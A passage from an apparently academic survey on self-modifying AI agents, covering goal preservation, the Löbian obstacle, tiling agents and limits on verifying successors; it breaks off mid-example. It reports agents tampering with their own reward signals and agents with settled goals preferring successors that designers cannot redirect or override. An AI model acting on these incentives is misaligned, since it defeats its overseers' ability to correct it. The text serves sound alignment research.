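This doesn't contradict the theorem, even though Everitt and colleagues describe Orseau and Ring's value functions as equivalent to their realistic ones. The theorem assumes that the agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself. The scientist and the Cat violate this assumption because they respond to the change itself and not just to what the successor does. The assumption is reasonable if nobody can inspect the agent, but much less so for a program on a developer's computer, or among agents that can read each other's code, where an agent could get a better bargain by changing its goal.

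Keeping a goal also doesn't guarantee that the agent does what its designers intended. The realistic chess agent won't change its utility function, but the theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that every move earns a full reward. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studies agents that can alter their own observations in this way. The agents that seek reward, a specific goal or correct predictions all do this, but the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't do it consistently. Orseau explained the difference in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview published by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk. He said that an agent can fake a reward but can't learn anything by planting information it already has.

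If the environment can also overwrite the agent's program, the reward-seeking agent has a reason to protect that program. In a simplified case, Ring and Orseau find that it behaves just like the survival agent. It would choose successors that maintain the false reward. These would preserve its goal perfectly but would be useless to anyone who wanted an agent that plays chess.

### Imperfect reasoners and unsettled goals

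The theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best action, which no real system does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) reports that the result no longer holds for agents that sometimes choose a worse action, have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model of the world or discount the future incorrectly. Self-modification can make such agents' performance deteriorate exponentially and gradually misalign an agent that started out aligned.

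Errors could compound faster here than in a line of copies with a fixed error rate, because an agent that makes small mistakes can choose a successor that makes slightly larger ones. If each version were twice as likely to make a serious mistake as the one before, a risk of 0.05 percent would grow to about 51 percent after ten replacements. Real agents might do better, for example by checking each other's work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

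Reasoning about a successor is itself a problem. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) warn that a method of reasoning that is too powerful can lead an agent to inconsistencies and obviously bad modifications, while one that is too weak can rule out obviously good ones.

Everitt and colleagues make a related assumption, that the agent knows what each modification would do to its future behaviour, and say that later work should relax it. An agent that overlooks a side effect of a change is in the same position as the ignorant agent with respect to that side effect. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel prove that any agent able to handle a wide range of multi-step tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This is some reason to expect general agents to foresee the consequences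 of their actions. But a model good enough for running a factory need not include the effects of editing the agent's own program.

The assumption of a known and fixed utility function matters even more. For example, two agents might both build petrol cars today. The first has a utility function that counts petrol cars, and its designers plan to replace it as they learn more about what people want. The second has a fixed utility function that counts whatever kind of car people turn out to want, and its current best guess is petrol cars.

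If the first agent is realistic, it would prefer a successor whose goal the designers can't replace, since any replacement would mean fewer petrol cars. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent whose utility function changes as it learns has an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns. The second agent would also preserve its goal, but it would want a successor that keeps listening and that people can redirect, because new information helps it achieve that goal.

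Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly distinguishes agents that treat their goal as settled from agents that are unsure of it. Agents with settled goals have a reason to reduce the chance that humans will override them. Uncertain agents prefer to defer to humans, at least if they judge their own uncertainty well and the humans are reasonably rational. Clark acknowledges disagreement about how often real systems have settled goals.

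### Goals that nobody wrote down

A trained neural network has no line of code that contains its utility function, though its behaviour can sometimes be described as pursuing a goal. Training does not install one of the three value functions either. If a network never had a chance to modify itself during training, it got no feedback on such choices, so it might resemble the realistic agent, the ignorant agent or neither.

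The case for goal preservation is therefore weaker for trained networks than for the agents in the theorems, though it doesn't disappear. Clark cites Krakovna and Kramar, who argue that agents that learn some goal compatible with their training are likely to avoid being shut down in new situations, but they assume that training produces a goal. Clark also discusses the philosopher Gallow, who finds that an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards keeping those desires, but finds no similar bias towards survival. This result is much weaker support than a proof because the size of the bias is unknown, and training doesn't select goals at random.

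Even a network that tried to pass on its goal might have difficulty doing so. It could describe the goal in a prompt, write training examples or design a reward, but each requires it to know what that goal is. Suppose a network learned to run a warehouse, and throughout its training every delivered parcel also appeared in a log. Its behaviour would fit the goals of delivering parcels and filling the log equally well. If it trained a successor on its own past decisions, the successor could end up with either goal, and tests that resembled the training wouldn't reveal which. Holtman's factory agent could ignore differences that never affect behaviour because it knew the whole future. The warehouse network can't know in advance whether a parcel will be logged as delivered but lost, in which case the two goals could call for different actions.

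An exact copy avoids this difficulty, because copying the weights also copies the goal, even if no one can say what it is. An agent that cared about its goal but couldn't state it would have a good reason to prefer copies to successors, even if a successor would be more capable.

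## Whether an agent can trust a successor it cannot predict

An agent that gives its successor the right goal still needs a reason to expect the successor's decisions to serve that goal. The agent can check what a simple helper would do in each situation the helper might meet, but it can't do this with a successor more capable than itself. A chess program that could predict every move of a stronger program would play just as well, because it could make those moves itself.

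The maker therefore has to reason about how the successor makes decisions. If the maker knows that the stronger program looks further ahead and tries to win, it might expect the program to win without knowing how. Researchers call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats it as a requirement for any realistic theory of trust between agents. A theory that works only when the maker can predict exactly what its successor will do omits the harder problem of trusting a successor it cannot predict.

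Some theories assume that an agent can predict its successor. MIRI researchers have studied reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let a program predict the output of any program, including itself. An agent with such a device could look up its successor's decisions before building it. Demski (2024) agrees in *Seeking Collaborators* that trust is easy under these conditions, but adds that our universe doesn't seem to allow this kind of computation.

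In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky announced a paper, written with Marcello Herreshoff, that stated the problem mathematically. The announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, introduces the tiling agent, whose decision rule approves building agents with the same kind of decision rule and the same goal, so that the pattern repeats from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the most straightforward design for such an agent fails.

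### Where the maker gets stuck

Suppose a maker controls the gates of a dam above a town. An action is safe if it doesn't flood the town, and the maker takes an action only after proving it safe. Its proofs use a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. T contains Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) and a description of the dam. The maker is deciding whether to hand the gates to a faster successor that uses the same T and follows the same rule.

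Handing over is also an action, so the maker needs a proof that it is safe. It can get most of the way:

1. The maker reads the successor's program and proves that the successor never moves a gate without first finding a proof in T that the move is safe.
2. So for every move the successor makes, T proves that the move is safe.
3. The maker wants to conclude that every move the successor makes is safe.

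To get from "T proves that the move is safe" to "the move is safe", the maker would have to prove, using T, that whatever T proves about safety is true.

The maker relies on T all the time without needing a general view about whether T is reliable. When it proves that opening gate 3 is safe, it has the conclusion itself and can act on it. With a successor, it knows only that there will be some proof about some move. It can't inspect a proof that nobody has found yet, so it does need a general view of T's reliability.

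### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows that the maker can't close the gap. For any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

Let φ be the statement "opening all the gates at once is safe". If T proved that all its safety proofs were correct, it would prove that if T proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove φ, and the maker would open all the gates and flood the town. Any system that lets the maker approve its successor in this way would also let the maker approve every other action.

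To prove the theorem, let □φ mean "T proves φ", and suppose that T proves □φ → φ. A technique of Gödel's lets us construct a self-referential sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). In words, L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ".

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves □L → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves L, it also proves □L, because it can check its own proofs.
3. From these two results T proves φ. So □L → □φ, and T is strong enough to carry out this whole argument itself.
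4. We supposed that T proves □φ → φ, so it also proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. T therefore proves □L, and together with step 4 this gives a proof of φ.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives the special case where φ is a contradiction. The theorem then implies that a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction. This result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

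Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the maker's difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It would arise even if the successor were an exact copy of the maker, or the maker itself at a later time, so it does not depend on the successor being more capable. Löb's theorem does allow the maker to trust the proof system T about any move that T already proves safe, but the maker would then have to find all those proofs in advance and would hardly need the successor.

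Real programs cannot search for proofs forever, but limiting the length of the proofs they consider does not give the maker a general way around the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) contains a version of Löb's theorem, based on work by Critch, for a program that considers only proofs up to some length k. Roughly, if the system can verify for every large k that a proof of a statement within that length would make the statement true, then it has such a proof once k is large enough.

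### A problem about chocolate

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a post by the LessWrong user cousin_it, reduces the problem to a small puzzle. A program is either offered chocolate or shown another program's source code and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. The program wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those successors accept, and so on.

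A winning program is easy to write. It can say yes to chocolate and refuse all successors, or accept only successors whose source code is identical to its own. But a program that accepts only identical code would reject any improved version, and even a copy of itself with a variable renamed.

A more useful program would accept any successor that Peano arithmetic proves to be a winner. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, this program is a winner too, but it turns down an exact copy of itself because Peano arithmetic can't prove that the program is a winner. If it could, it would also prove that the program never accepts a chocolate-refuser, and therefore that no proof shows a chocolate-refuser to be a winner. Since Peano arithmetic proves that chocolate-refusers are losers, it would then have proved that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, but it can't prove its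 own consistency.

Suppose the program accepts a successor Y if Peano arithmetic proves "if I am a winner, so is Y". It would then accept a copy of itself, since the statement is trivial in that case, but it would also accept every other successor, including those that refuse chocolate. If Peano arithmetic proves the statement for some Y, the program accepts Y, and by the definition of winning it can then be a winner only if Y is one. So if the statement is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem then implies that the statement is provable for every Y.

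In the post's solution, the program accepts a successor Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y can't lose sooner than the program itself. Refusing chocolate counts as losing in one step, accepting a successor that refuses it counts as losing in two, and so on. The program says yes to chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, its successors can't lose in one step either, so the program can't lose in two. Then its successors can't lose in two, and the same reasoning rules out losing in any number of steps.

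The program accepts copies of itself and anything that Peano arithmetic proves is a winner. It avoids the trap because accepting now counts as a step. If the program accepts Y and can't lose in n steps, it follows only that Y can't lose in n − 1 steps, which is slightly too weak for Löb's theorem to apply.

But the program can't prove that it is a winner. The argument assumes Peano arithmetic is reliable, and only someone outside the system can make that assumption. The rule also compares the successor with its maker instead of with an independent standard. If a maker had a flaw that took ten generations to cause harm, the rule would let it choose a successor with the same flaw.

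### Weaker successors and a number nobody knows

The maker at the dam could instead give its successor a weaker formal system. Let T₀ be its original system. T₁ adds the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A maker that uses T₃ can prove that a successor using T₂ is safe, because T₃ includes the axiom that whatever T₂ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent using T₀ cannot approve a successor this way, because the sequence has no weaker system.

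Starting with T₁₀₀₀ allows a longer chain of successors, but the chain still ends. One can define a system that trusts every Tₙ, but its successor must use some particular Tₙ, which again limits how many successors can follow. Larger infinite starting points have the same problem.

Each successor is also worse at mathematics than its maker. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones after every cut, and the player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic proves this for each height of monster separately but not for all heights at once. A system that adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic's proofs are reliable can prove it for all heights. A maker that wants a more capable successor would be reluctant to build one without such abilities.

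Another approach is to run the sequence in the other direction, so that each agent trusts the next and no system grows weaker. The simplest version is inconsistent, because T₀ can translate its own proofs into T₁ and thereby come to trust itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired it by having the nth agent trust the next only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Each agent can check its own number, so it trusts its successor, but it can't prove that all the numbers pass and even concludes that some number fails. These agents tile, but they all believe that set theory is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician accepts.

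Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism does better. It adds to the agent's proof system a symbol κ for a whole number whose value the agent doesn't know. The agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe for the next κ steps. Parametric polymorphism also adds the axiom that if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, then the same statement is true of κ − 1.

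Suppose the successor at the dam takes over after one step and acts only on proofs that the town will stay dry for κ steps from then on. The axiom lets the maker conclude that the town will stay dry for κ − 1 steps after the handover. The handover takes one step, so the total is κ, which is what the maker's rule requires. The maker and the successor use the same system, and the line of successors can continue indefinitely.

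The axiom doesn't make the system inconsistent. If κ is 0, the axiom has no effect. If the system's axioms all hold when κ is some number n, then everything the system proves also holds for n, so the new axiom holds when κ is n + 1. κ can therefore be any whole number, and an outside observer can conclude that the agents are safe for any finite number of steps. But it isn't clear what κ would mean to an agent that believed these axioms. The method also needs a goal that makes sense for a limited number of steps, such as keeping a town dry, and it fits less well with a goal like finishing a bridge at some unspecified time.

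Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, weakens what the maker has to believe about the proofs. Weaver's systems use a notion of assertibility that is weaker than truth, and they can affirm their own reliability in this sense. This works well if the maker only needs to accept another agent's judgment that one particular action has a proof. Handing over control is much harder to justify this way, because the maker must affirm in advance every judgment the other agent might make.

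Weaver therefore suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The faster agent at the dam would look for good moves and the maker would carry them out. This makes the faster agent a subagent rather than a successor, and the maker has to keep operating the dam. If the subagent also sent its proofs, the maker could check them one at a time, which is usually much quicker than finding them. The dam could then be operated only as fast as the maker could check the proofs.

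### Proving that there will be a proof

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) returns to the chocolate problem with a different idea, which Payor says someone else proposed 13 years earlier. The program accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor is good, under a new definition of "good". A good program says yes to chocolate and accepts a successor only if there is a proof that the successor is good in the same sense. The definition is circular, but it refers to itself only inside "there is a proof that", and logicians have a standard method for constructing such definitions.

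The program can now accept itself. It accepts chocolate, and it accepts a successor only when there is a proof that the successor is good, so it meets the definition almost by construction. It can prove this without assuming that proofs are correct. It also accepts the program that couldn't accept itself, and every successor that program would have accepted.

The program has shown only that each of its descendants will come with a proof. Somebody who believes that Peano arithmetic proves only truths can conclude that the descendants will all say yes to chocolate, but the program can't. One commenter worried that the circular definition might have many solutions, in which case the program would trust copies of itself but not slight variants, but withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

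Payor describes the solution as brittle and gives the example of a successor that accepts others when it finds a proof that a proof of their goodness exists. This successor seems just as safe, yet Payor's program rejects it, because the program can't infer "a proof exists" from "there is a proof that a proof exists". Payor thinks the careful adjustment of the definition should follow from a better general theory of how systems know about themselves, which nobody has yet.

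Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had earlier considered a similar rule, under which an agent must prove that its actions in the world are safe and that its changes to itself lead to agents that follow the same rule. The rule avoids the obstacle, but it requires a clear distinction between acting on the world and changing agents. In the chocolate problem, the two questions are separated in this way in advance. At a real dam, an agent could order a machine that reprograms the control system, and it is hard to say which part of the rule would apply.

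### The objection that nobody acts on proofs

None of this seems to describe real AI systems. A language model doesn't wait for a proof before it acts, and neither does a person. Hibbard (2014) objects that proofs about an agent's environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is a good objection in the dam example, because a proof that the town will stay dry is only as good as the description of the dam in T, and the maker got that description from measurements.

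The usual reply is that the obstacle applies to any agent that reasons about its own reliability. The strongest support for it comes from Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, who derives Löb's theorem for belief instead of proof. It holds for any agent that meets four conditions:

- It can consider sentences that refer to its own beliefs.
- It believes whatever follows from its beliefs.
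- Whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it.
- It believes every theorem of the logic that describes it.

If such an agent believes "if I believe φ, then φ is true", it also believes φ. The most common logic of belief meets the last three conditions and also requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent. Ahrenbach shows that if the agent can consider sentences about its own beliefs, it believes a contradiction. The problem is even worse in the most common logic of knowledge, which has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. An agent that can refer to its own knowledge would then know every statement, including false ones.

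So the obstacle can also arise for agents that don't search for proofs. But the conditions describe an ideal reasoner, and real agents don't meet them. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, and a neural network can rely on its own conclusions without an argument that they are reliable. Löb's theorem would limit how such an agent could justify trusting a successor if the agent reasoned carefully and had all-or-nothing beliefs, but it doesn't prevent the agent from building one.

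*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes roughly this view. It accepts that the obstacle rules out fully certifying a successor and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. According to the paper, such limits constrain how far a system can improve itself but don't make self-improvement impossible.

### Trust in degrees

Probabilities change the problem because the proof of Löb's theorem assumes that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs. Suppose an agent counts as believing any statement it considers at least 90 percent likely. It might believe A, and believe that A implies B, but give B a probability of only 80 percent, in which case the proof no longer works. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, but Demski and colleagues note that this did not yet show that probabilistic agents would tile.

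A probabilistic agent can also take back its conclusions. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes a heuristic estimator, a procedure that would estimate a quantity from whatever arguments it has and revise the estimate as new arguments arrive. If the estimator trusts itself, learning that a good argument exists for a quantity being large should be enough to raise its estimate, even if it hasn't seen the argument. Löb's theorem makes this kind of trust a problem for a proof system. It seems to cause no such problem for the estimator, though this is a conjecture, and no such estimator exists yet.

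A maker that accepts some risk must account for how that risk adds up over generations. A commenter on Payor's post suggested allowing each handover a small chance of failure, as long as the chances shrink fast enough. If the first handover has a 1 percent chance of failing and the chance halves with each later one, the total risk stays below 2 percent no matter how many handovers follow. But each maker can then accept only half the risk its own maker did, and by the eighth handover the permitted risk is less than 1 in 10,000.

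Payor replied by asking why the agent should trust the probabilities. An agent could easily assign a 99.99 percent probability to its successor behaving well and be badly wrong. The best answer Payor knew of was logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016.

A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. For example, it might assign a 10 percent probability to the millionth digit of π being 7 until it has had time to compute that digit. The probabilities behave like prices in a market where simple computer programs trade bets on statements. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the inductor kept making the same kind of mistake, some strategy could profit from it without limit, so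 the mistakes can't go on forever.

One consequence is a form of self-trust. Suppose the inductor estimates today how likely a statement is, given that it will assign the statement a probability of 90 percent next year. In the long run, this estimate approaches 90 percent. The inductor can defer to its future estimate without predicting that estimate or the reasoning behind it, which is very close to what Vingean reflection requires.

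The guarantee has serious weaknesses for a maker. It holds only in the limit, and early on the probabilities can be almost anything. Exceptions must eventually become rare or small, but nobody can say in advance when. A maker about to hand over control of a dam must make a single decision and can't wait for the limit. The result also concerns only an inductor's trust in its own later beliefs, so it doesn't cover a successor with a different design.

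Beliefs alone don't determine actions either. A successor could make excellent predictions and use them for a purpose that conflicts with its maker's goals. So the result has to be combined with a decision rule, which has proved difficult. LessWrong's list of posts on *tiling agents* includes "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard", from June 2018.

### Tiling without proofs

Demski and colleagues define trust through preferences instead of proofs, so that an earlier version of an agent trusts a later one if it wouldn't want to modify the later version when given the chance. They study agents that maximise expected utility under updateless decision theory, a rule that chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Their main theorem gives conditions under which such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

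Suppose the agent at the dam could either fix tomorrow's gate setting today or decide tomorrow. It currently gives the three possible settings expected utilities of 6, 7 and 5, so fixing the best one today has an expected utility of 7. If the agent knows that it will use the same decision rule tomorrow, it can expect at least 7 from waiting, so it has no reason to fix the setting today. It doesn't have to predict which setting it will choose. This result goes further than a simpler theorem in the same paper, in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once and so has no later decisions to trust.

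The theorem could fail if the agent in this example knew it sometimes made mistakes. It might then expect only 6.5 from tomorrow's decision and would rather fix the setting now. To rule this out, the theorem assumes that the agent values "whatever turns out to be best" at least as highly as the option that really is best. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decisions at different times don't work against each other.

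Its restriction on self-modification is just as severe. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one situation and must not force any further modification. The theorem does not cover an agent that rewrites its whole program or builds a new one from scratch. Demski and colleagues expect that future work can relax this restriction considerably, but they think some limits will remain. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

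*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends the theorem to agents that learn and make mistakes. If the agent undervalues its future choice by an amount ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, it prefers a modification by at most ε. In the example above, ε is 0.5, so the agent would give up no more than 0.5 to fix the setting today. The paper also shows that in certain settings the average error falls towards zero as the agent learns.

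But to learn in the version with the fewest assumptions about the environment, the agent must keep trying every relevant combination of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. That is reasonable for gate settings but much less so for a decision the agent makes only once. The paper also leaves open what happens if the successor has its own system of beliefs instead of sharing the original agent's, as is normal when one agent builds another.

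### Why the proof-based approach lost support

By November 2024, Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier work on tiling who was still pursuing it. Demski suggests that expectations about the speed of AI progress are part of the reason, since tiling theorems are still far from yielding concrete advice about real systems. Some proof-based work continued, as Payor's post appeared six months later, but it contains only a small result about a toy problem.

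In a reply to a comment on the 2024 call, Demski explained why the proof-based version had become less interesting. Probabilistic results seemed strong enough to be useful and had "much less suspicious-looking solutions". Demski also thought that maximising expected value was a better description of how agents behave than acting on proofs, and that researchers should try to prove properties of a whole system instead of requiring a separate proof of safety for every action. The suspicion about the older solutions seems fair, because the agents that tile by doubting set theory satisfy the formal requirements but would be an odd way to build an AI.

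Demski still expects reasoning similar to Löb's theorem to matter when agents try to cooperate. He hopes to replace the theorem itself with Payor's lemma, a related result that may make cooperation more robust.

The commenter had asked whether anyone needs to solve the Löbian obstacle, since developers could keep one part of the learning algorithm fixed and let the rest become very capable. The system would never have to approve a change to its own foundations, and it might be easier to argue that it would turn out well. This would avoid the problem if the fixed part stayed fixed. Demski answered that if nobody understands the algorithm that training produces, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. A rule against changing the foundations would then have to hold even if those agents tried to change them.

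Tiling also covers only part of what a maker needs, because it concerns whether a later agent keeps an earlier one's properties. A maker could fully trust a successor's goal and decision rule and still be unable to tell whether it would do the job better. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies whether any procedure can verify that a proposed change is an improvement.

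## Whether an agent can build, or recognise, a better successor

An agent that wants a better successor has to build one and recognise that it is better. Theorems set limits on both under idealised conditions, but several research groups have built systems that improve themselves by trial and error, with considerable success.

### Programs that print programs

Alexander (2020) asks in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* whether an artificial general intelligence can create a more intelligent one without outside help. An agent that can build agents does more than print programs, because the programs it prints should also be able to build agents, and so should the programs they print.

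Alexander captures this with a set of programs in which a program belongs if and only if everything it prints also belongs. Several sets meet this condition, and Alexander uses the smallest, which excludes, for example, a program that only prints itself. If you run a program in the smallest set, then run one of the programs it printed, and so on, you always reach a program that prints nothing.

The value of each program in the set is the smallest ordinal greater than the values of all the programs it prints. Ordinals extend the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and many more.

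| Program | What it prints | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing, because it stops at once | 0 |
| B | A | 1 |
| C | B | 2 |
| D | A, B, C and so on forever, where each program prints the one before it | ω |

A program that prints only D has the value ω + 1.

In Alexander's sense, an agent knows a fact if it would state that fact when told to spend eternity listing everything it knows. An agent is truthful if everything it knows is true. Its intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than the value of every program it knows to be in the set. An agent that recognises only the programs with whole-number values therefore has intelligence ω, and one that also recognises D has at least ω + 1.

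No agent can recognise every program in the set. If one could, someone could write a program that printed exactly the members of the set. That program would also be a member, so it would print itself, and its value would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible. Alexander argues that this makes the set a good scale for measuring intelligence, because every agent has a level it can't reach and getting further takes a new idea.

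### Why a line of lone makers ends

Suppose a truthful agent X builds a truthful agent Y, and X knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful. Alexander proves that X is then more intelligent than Y:

1. X writes a program P that contains Y's code. P works out which programs Y would name if Y spent eternity naming members of the set, and prints each of them.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything P prints is in the set.
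3. A program that prints only members of the set is a member too, so X knows that P is in the set.
4. P's value is the smallest ordinal greater than the values of all the programs that Y recognises, which is the definition of Y's intelligence.
5. X's intelligence is greater than the value of any program it knows to be in the set, including P, so it is greater than Y's intelligence.

X only has to reason about P, not run it, so the proof works even if Y is far too complicated for X to simulate.

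If each agent in a line builds the next in this way, the ordinal measuring intelligence falls at every step, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals must end. For example, every ordinal below ω is a whole number, so if an agent at ω builds a successor at a billion, at most a billion steps remain. Similarly, the maker that gave each successor a weaker formal system, from T₃ down to T₀, would eventually run out of weaker systems.

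The same holds for an agent that rewrites itself, if the old version counts as X and the new one as Y. It also holds if X leaves part of Y's design to chance. If X knows that Y will be truthful however the random choices turn out, then every possible Y is truthful and ranks below X.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) gives the rigorous version and a corollary. Roughly, one agent "totally endorses" another if it knows the other's code and knows that the other is truthful. The corollary is that there is no endless sequence of agents in which each totally endorses the next. This holds under any definition of intelligence, so it applies even if ordinals don't measure intelligence.

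The 2020 paper's title refers to the biological principle, held by Darwin, that no organism fertilises itself for endless generations without occasionally crossing with another. Alexander's theorem has a similar exception. Suppose X and X′ each write half of Y's code, keep it secret and trust the other's half. Both can then trust Y, but neither can write the program P used in the proof, so the theorem does not require Y to rank below them.

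This loophole is limited. If a single agent X₀ built both X and X′, and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, then Y ranks below X₀. An agent therefore can't escape the theorem by making two assistants and telling them to keep secrets from each other. The secrecy also adds nothing to what Y knows. If Y does outrank X and X′, it is presumably because they knew different things and Y combines their knowledge.

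The theorem implies that an agent that knows its own code can't know that a copy of itself is truthful, even if the copy is. Such an agent can easily print a copy of itself. But if it also knew that the copy was truthful, it would have to be more intelligent than the copy, and therefore more intelligent than itself, which is impossible. Reinhardt proved an equivalent result in 1985, and it is closely related to the Löbian obstacle.

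### What the ranking leaves out

These agents know every logical consequence of what they know. By that standard, every program that knows the rules of chess also knows the best move in every position, because the rules determine it. A beginner's program and the strongest engine would therefore know the same things about chess. The engine is better because it finds good moves sooner, but the ranking does not account for speed.

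Alexander accepts that a lower-ranked successor could be faster than its maker and better at solving problems. A successor that finds in a day what its maker would need a century to find is better in practice. In a 2019 paper, Alexander presents the theorem as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines that design better ones still, but it is a weak reason if the better machines only need to be faster.

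The maker must also be certain that its successor is truthful. Without that condition, a lone agent can quite easily build a higher-ranked successor by giving it everything the maker knows plus the belief that the maker is truthful. If the maker is in fact truthful, then so is the successor, which totally endorses its maker and therefore outranks it. The maker can't know that this has worked, because it can't know that it is truthful itself. But an agent that was 99 percent sure of its own truthfulness might well go ahead.

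The assumption that a lone maker knows its creation's code is more reasonable. In a sense it holds even for a neural network, since whoever trained it has the weights. But having the weights isn't enough to know whether the network is truthful, so the theorem would rarely apply to neural networks.

A successor can also learn things after its creation. Alexander replies that at any moment it has made only finitely many observations, and that if the maker were told all of them, the maker would again rank higher. This is true, but it compares the successor with a maker that has the same information. The maker as it was when it finished building the successor might still rank lower.

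Finally, whether a line of successors can be endless depends on what each maker needs its successor to be right about. Logicians have studied sequences of formal systems in which each system proves that the next is reliable about some class of statements. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that an endless sequence exists if the systems only need to be reliable when they prove that some search will succeed, for example that a program will eventually stop. A maker that only needed its successors to be right about which programs stop could therefore start an endless line. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, proved that no endless sequence exists for a much richer class, which includes statements about every infinite sequence of numbers. Alexander's theorem needs the richer class, because a program belongs to the set only if no infinite path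 leads through its outputs.

Pakhomov and Walsh also showed that, for a wide range of systems, the countdown gives the same ordinal that logicians already used to measure a system's strength. This result gives some support to Alexander's choice of ordinals, at least as a measure of mathematical knowledge.

### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

An agent that can't prove its successor is better might test it instead. Such a test, called a gate, is a procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects the proposed successor. Ideally, a gate would be sound, accepting only improvements, and complete, accepting all of them. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser and colleagues prove that no automated gate can be both for all programs.

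They use a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. Suppose the current agent outputs 0, so its score is 0. Someone then proposes a successor that works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on its own code, to find out whether the gate would accept it.
2. If the gate would accept it, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate would reject it, it outputs 1.

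Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way. The candidate scores 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate either accepts a program that is no improvement or misses one that is. The gate can't find the score by running the candidate, because the candidate can't finish until the gate accepts or rejects it.

The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided that some program scores higher than another. Several obvious ways around it fail:

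- The gate could search a list of proposals for one improvement instead of judging every candidate. But the list can contain a candidate whose behaviour depends on what the search returns.
- The gate could flip coins and be wrong at most a third of the time. But then one could work through every possible series of flips, calculate the probability of acceptance and build a perfect gate from it.
- The developers could hide the gate's code. This makes the troublesome candidate harder to find, but it still exists.

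The theorem covers only procedures that a computer can carry out, so it doesn't apply to a gate that uses a person's judgment, but this doesn't imply that people would do any better.

The result is less damaging than it sounds. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Rejecting the contrary candidate also loses very little, because nobody needs a program that works only when rejected. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about gates is close to Rice's theorem of 1953. That theorem shows that no program can decide any nontrivial question about the behaviour of all programs, yet programmers have still been able to test software usefully.

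A more practical worry is how often a gate makes mistakes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers gates that classify changes statistically, and compares how often they accept dangerous changes and beneficial ones. If the rate of accepting dangerous changes must shrink quickly, for example in proportion to 1/n² at step n, the gate can't keep accepting beneficial changes indefinitely. That limit doesn't apply to the most favourable slower schedules, but the benefit still grows far more slowly than with a gate that verifies each change. This weakens the suggestion that a line of successors could keep its total risk small by making each handover less risky than the last.

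### A timed test and what it misses

The guarantees hold again if the gate's task is more limited. If the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, limits the time for producing each one and gives each candidate a fixed number of steps, it can run every candidate and pick one that scores higher than the current agent, if there is one. The contrary candidate is no longer a problem, because running the gate takes more steps than a single candidate is allowed. A candidate that tries to run the gate runs out of steps and scores 0.

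But the gate now guarantees only a better score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls. Here is their construction with six tasks:

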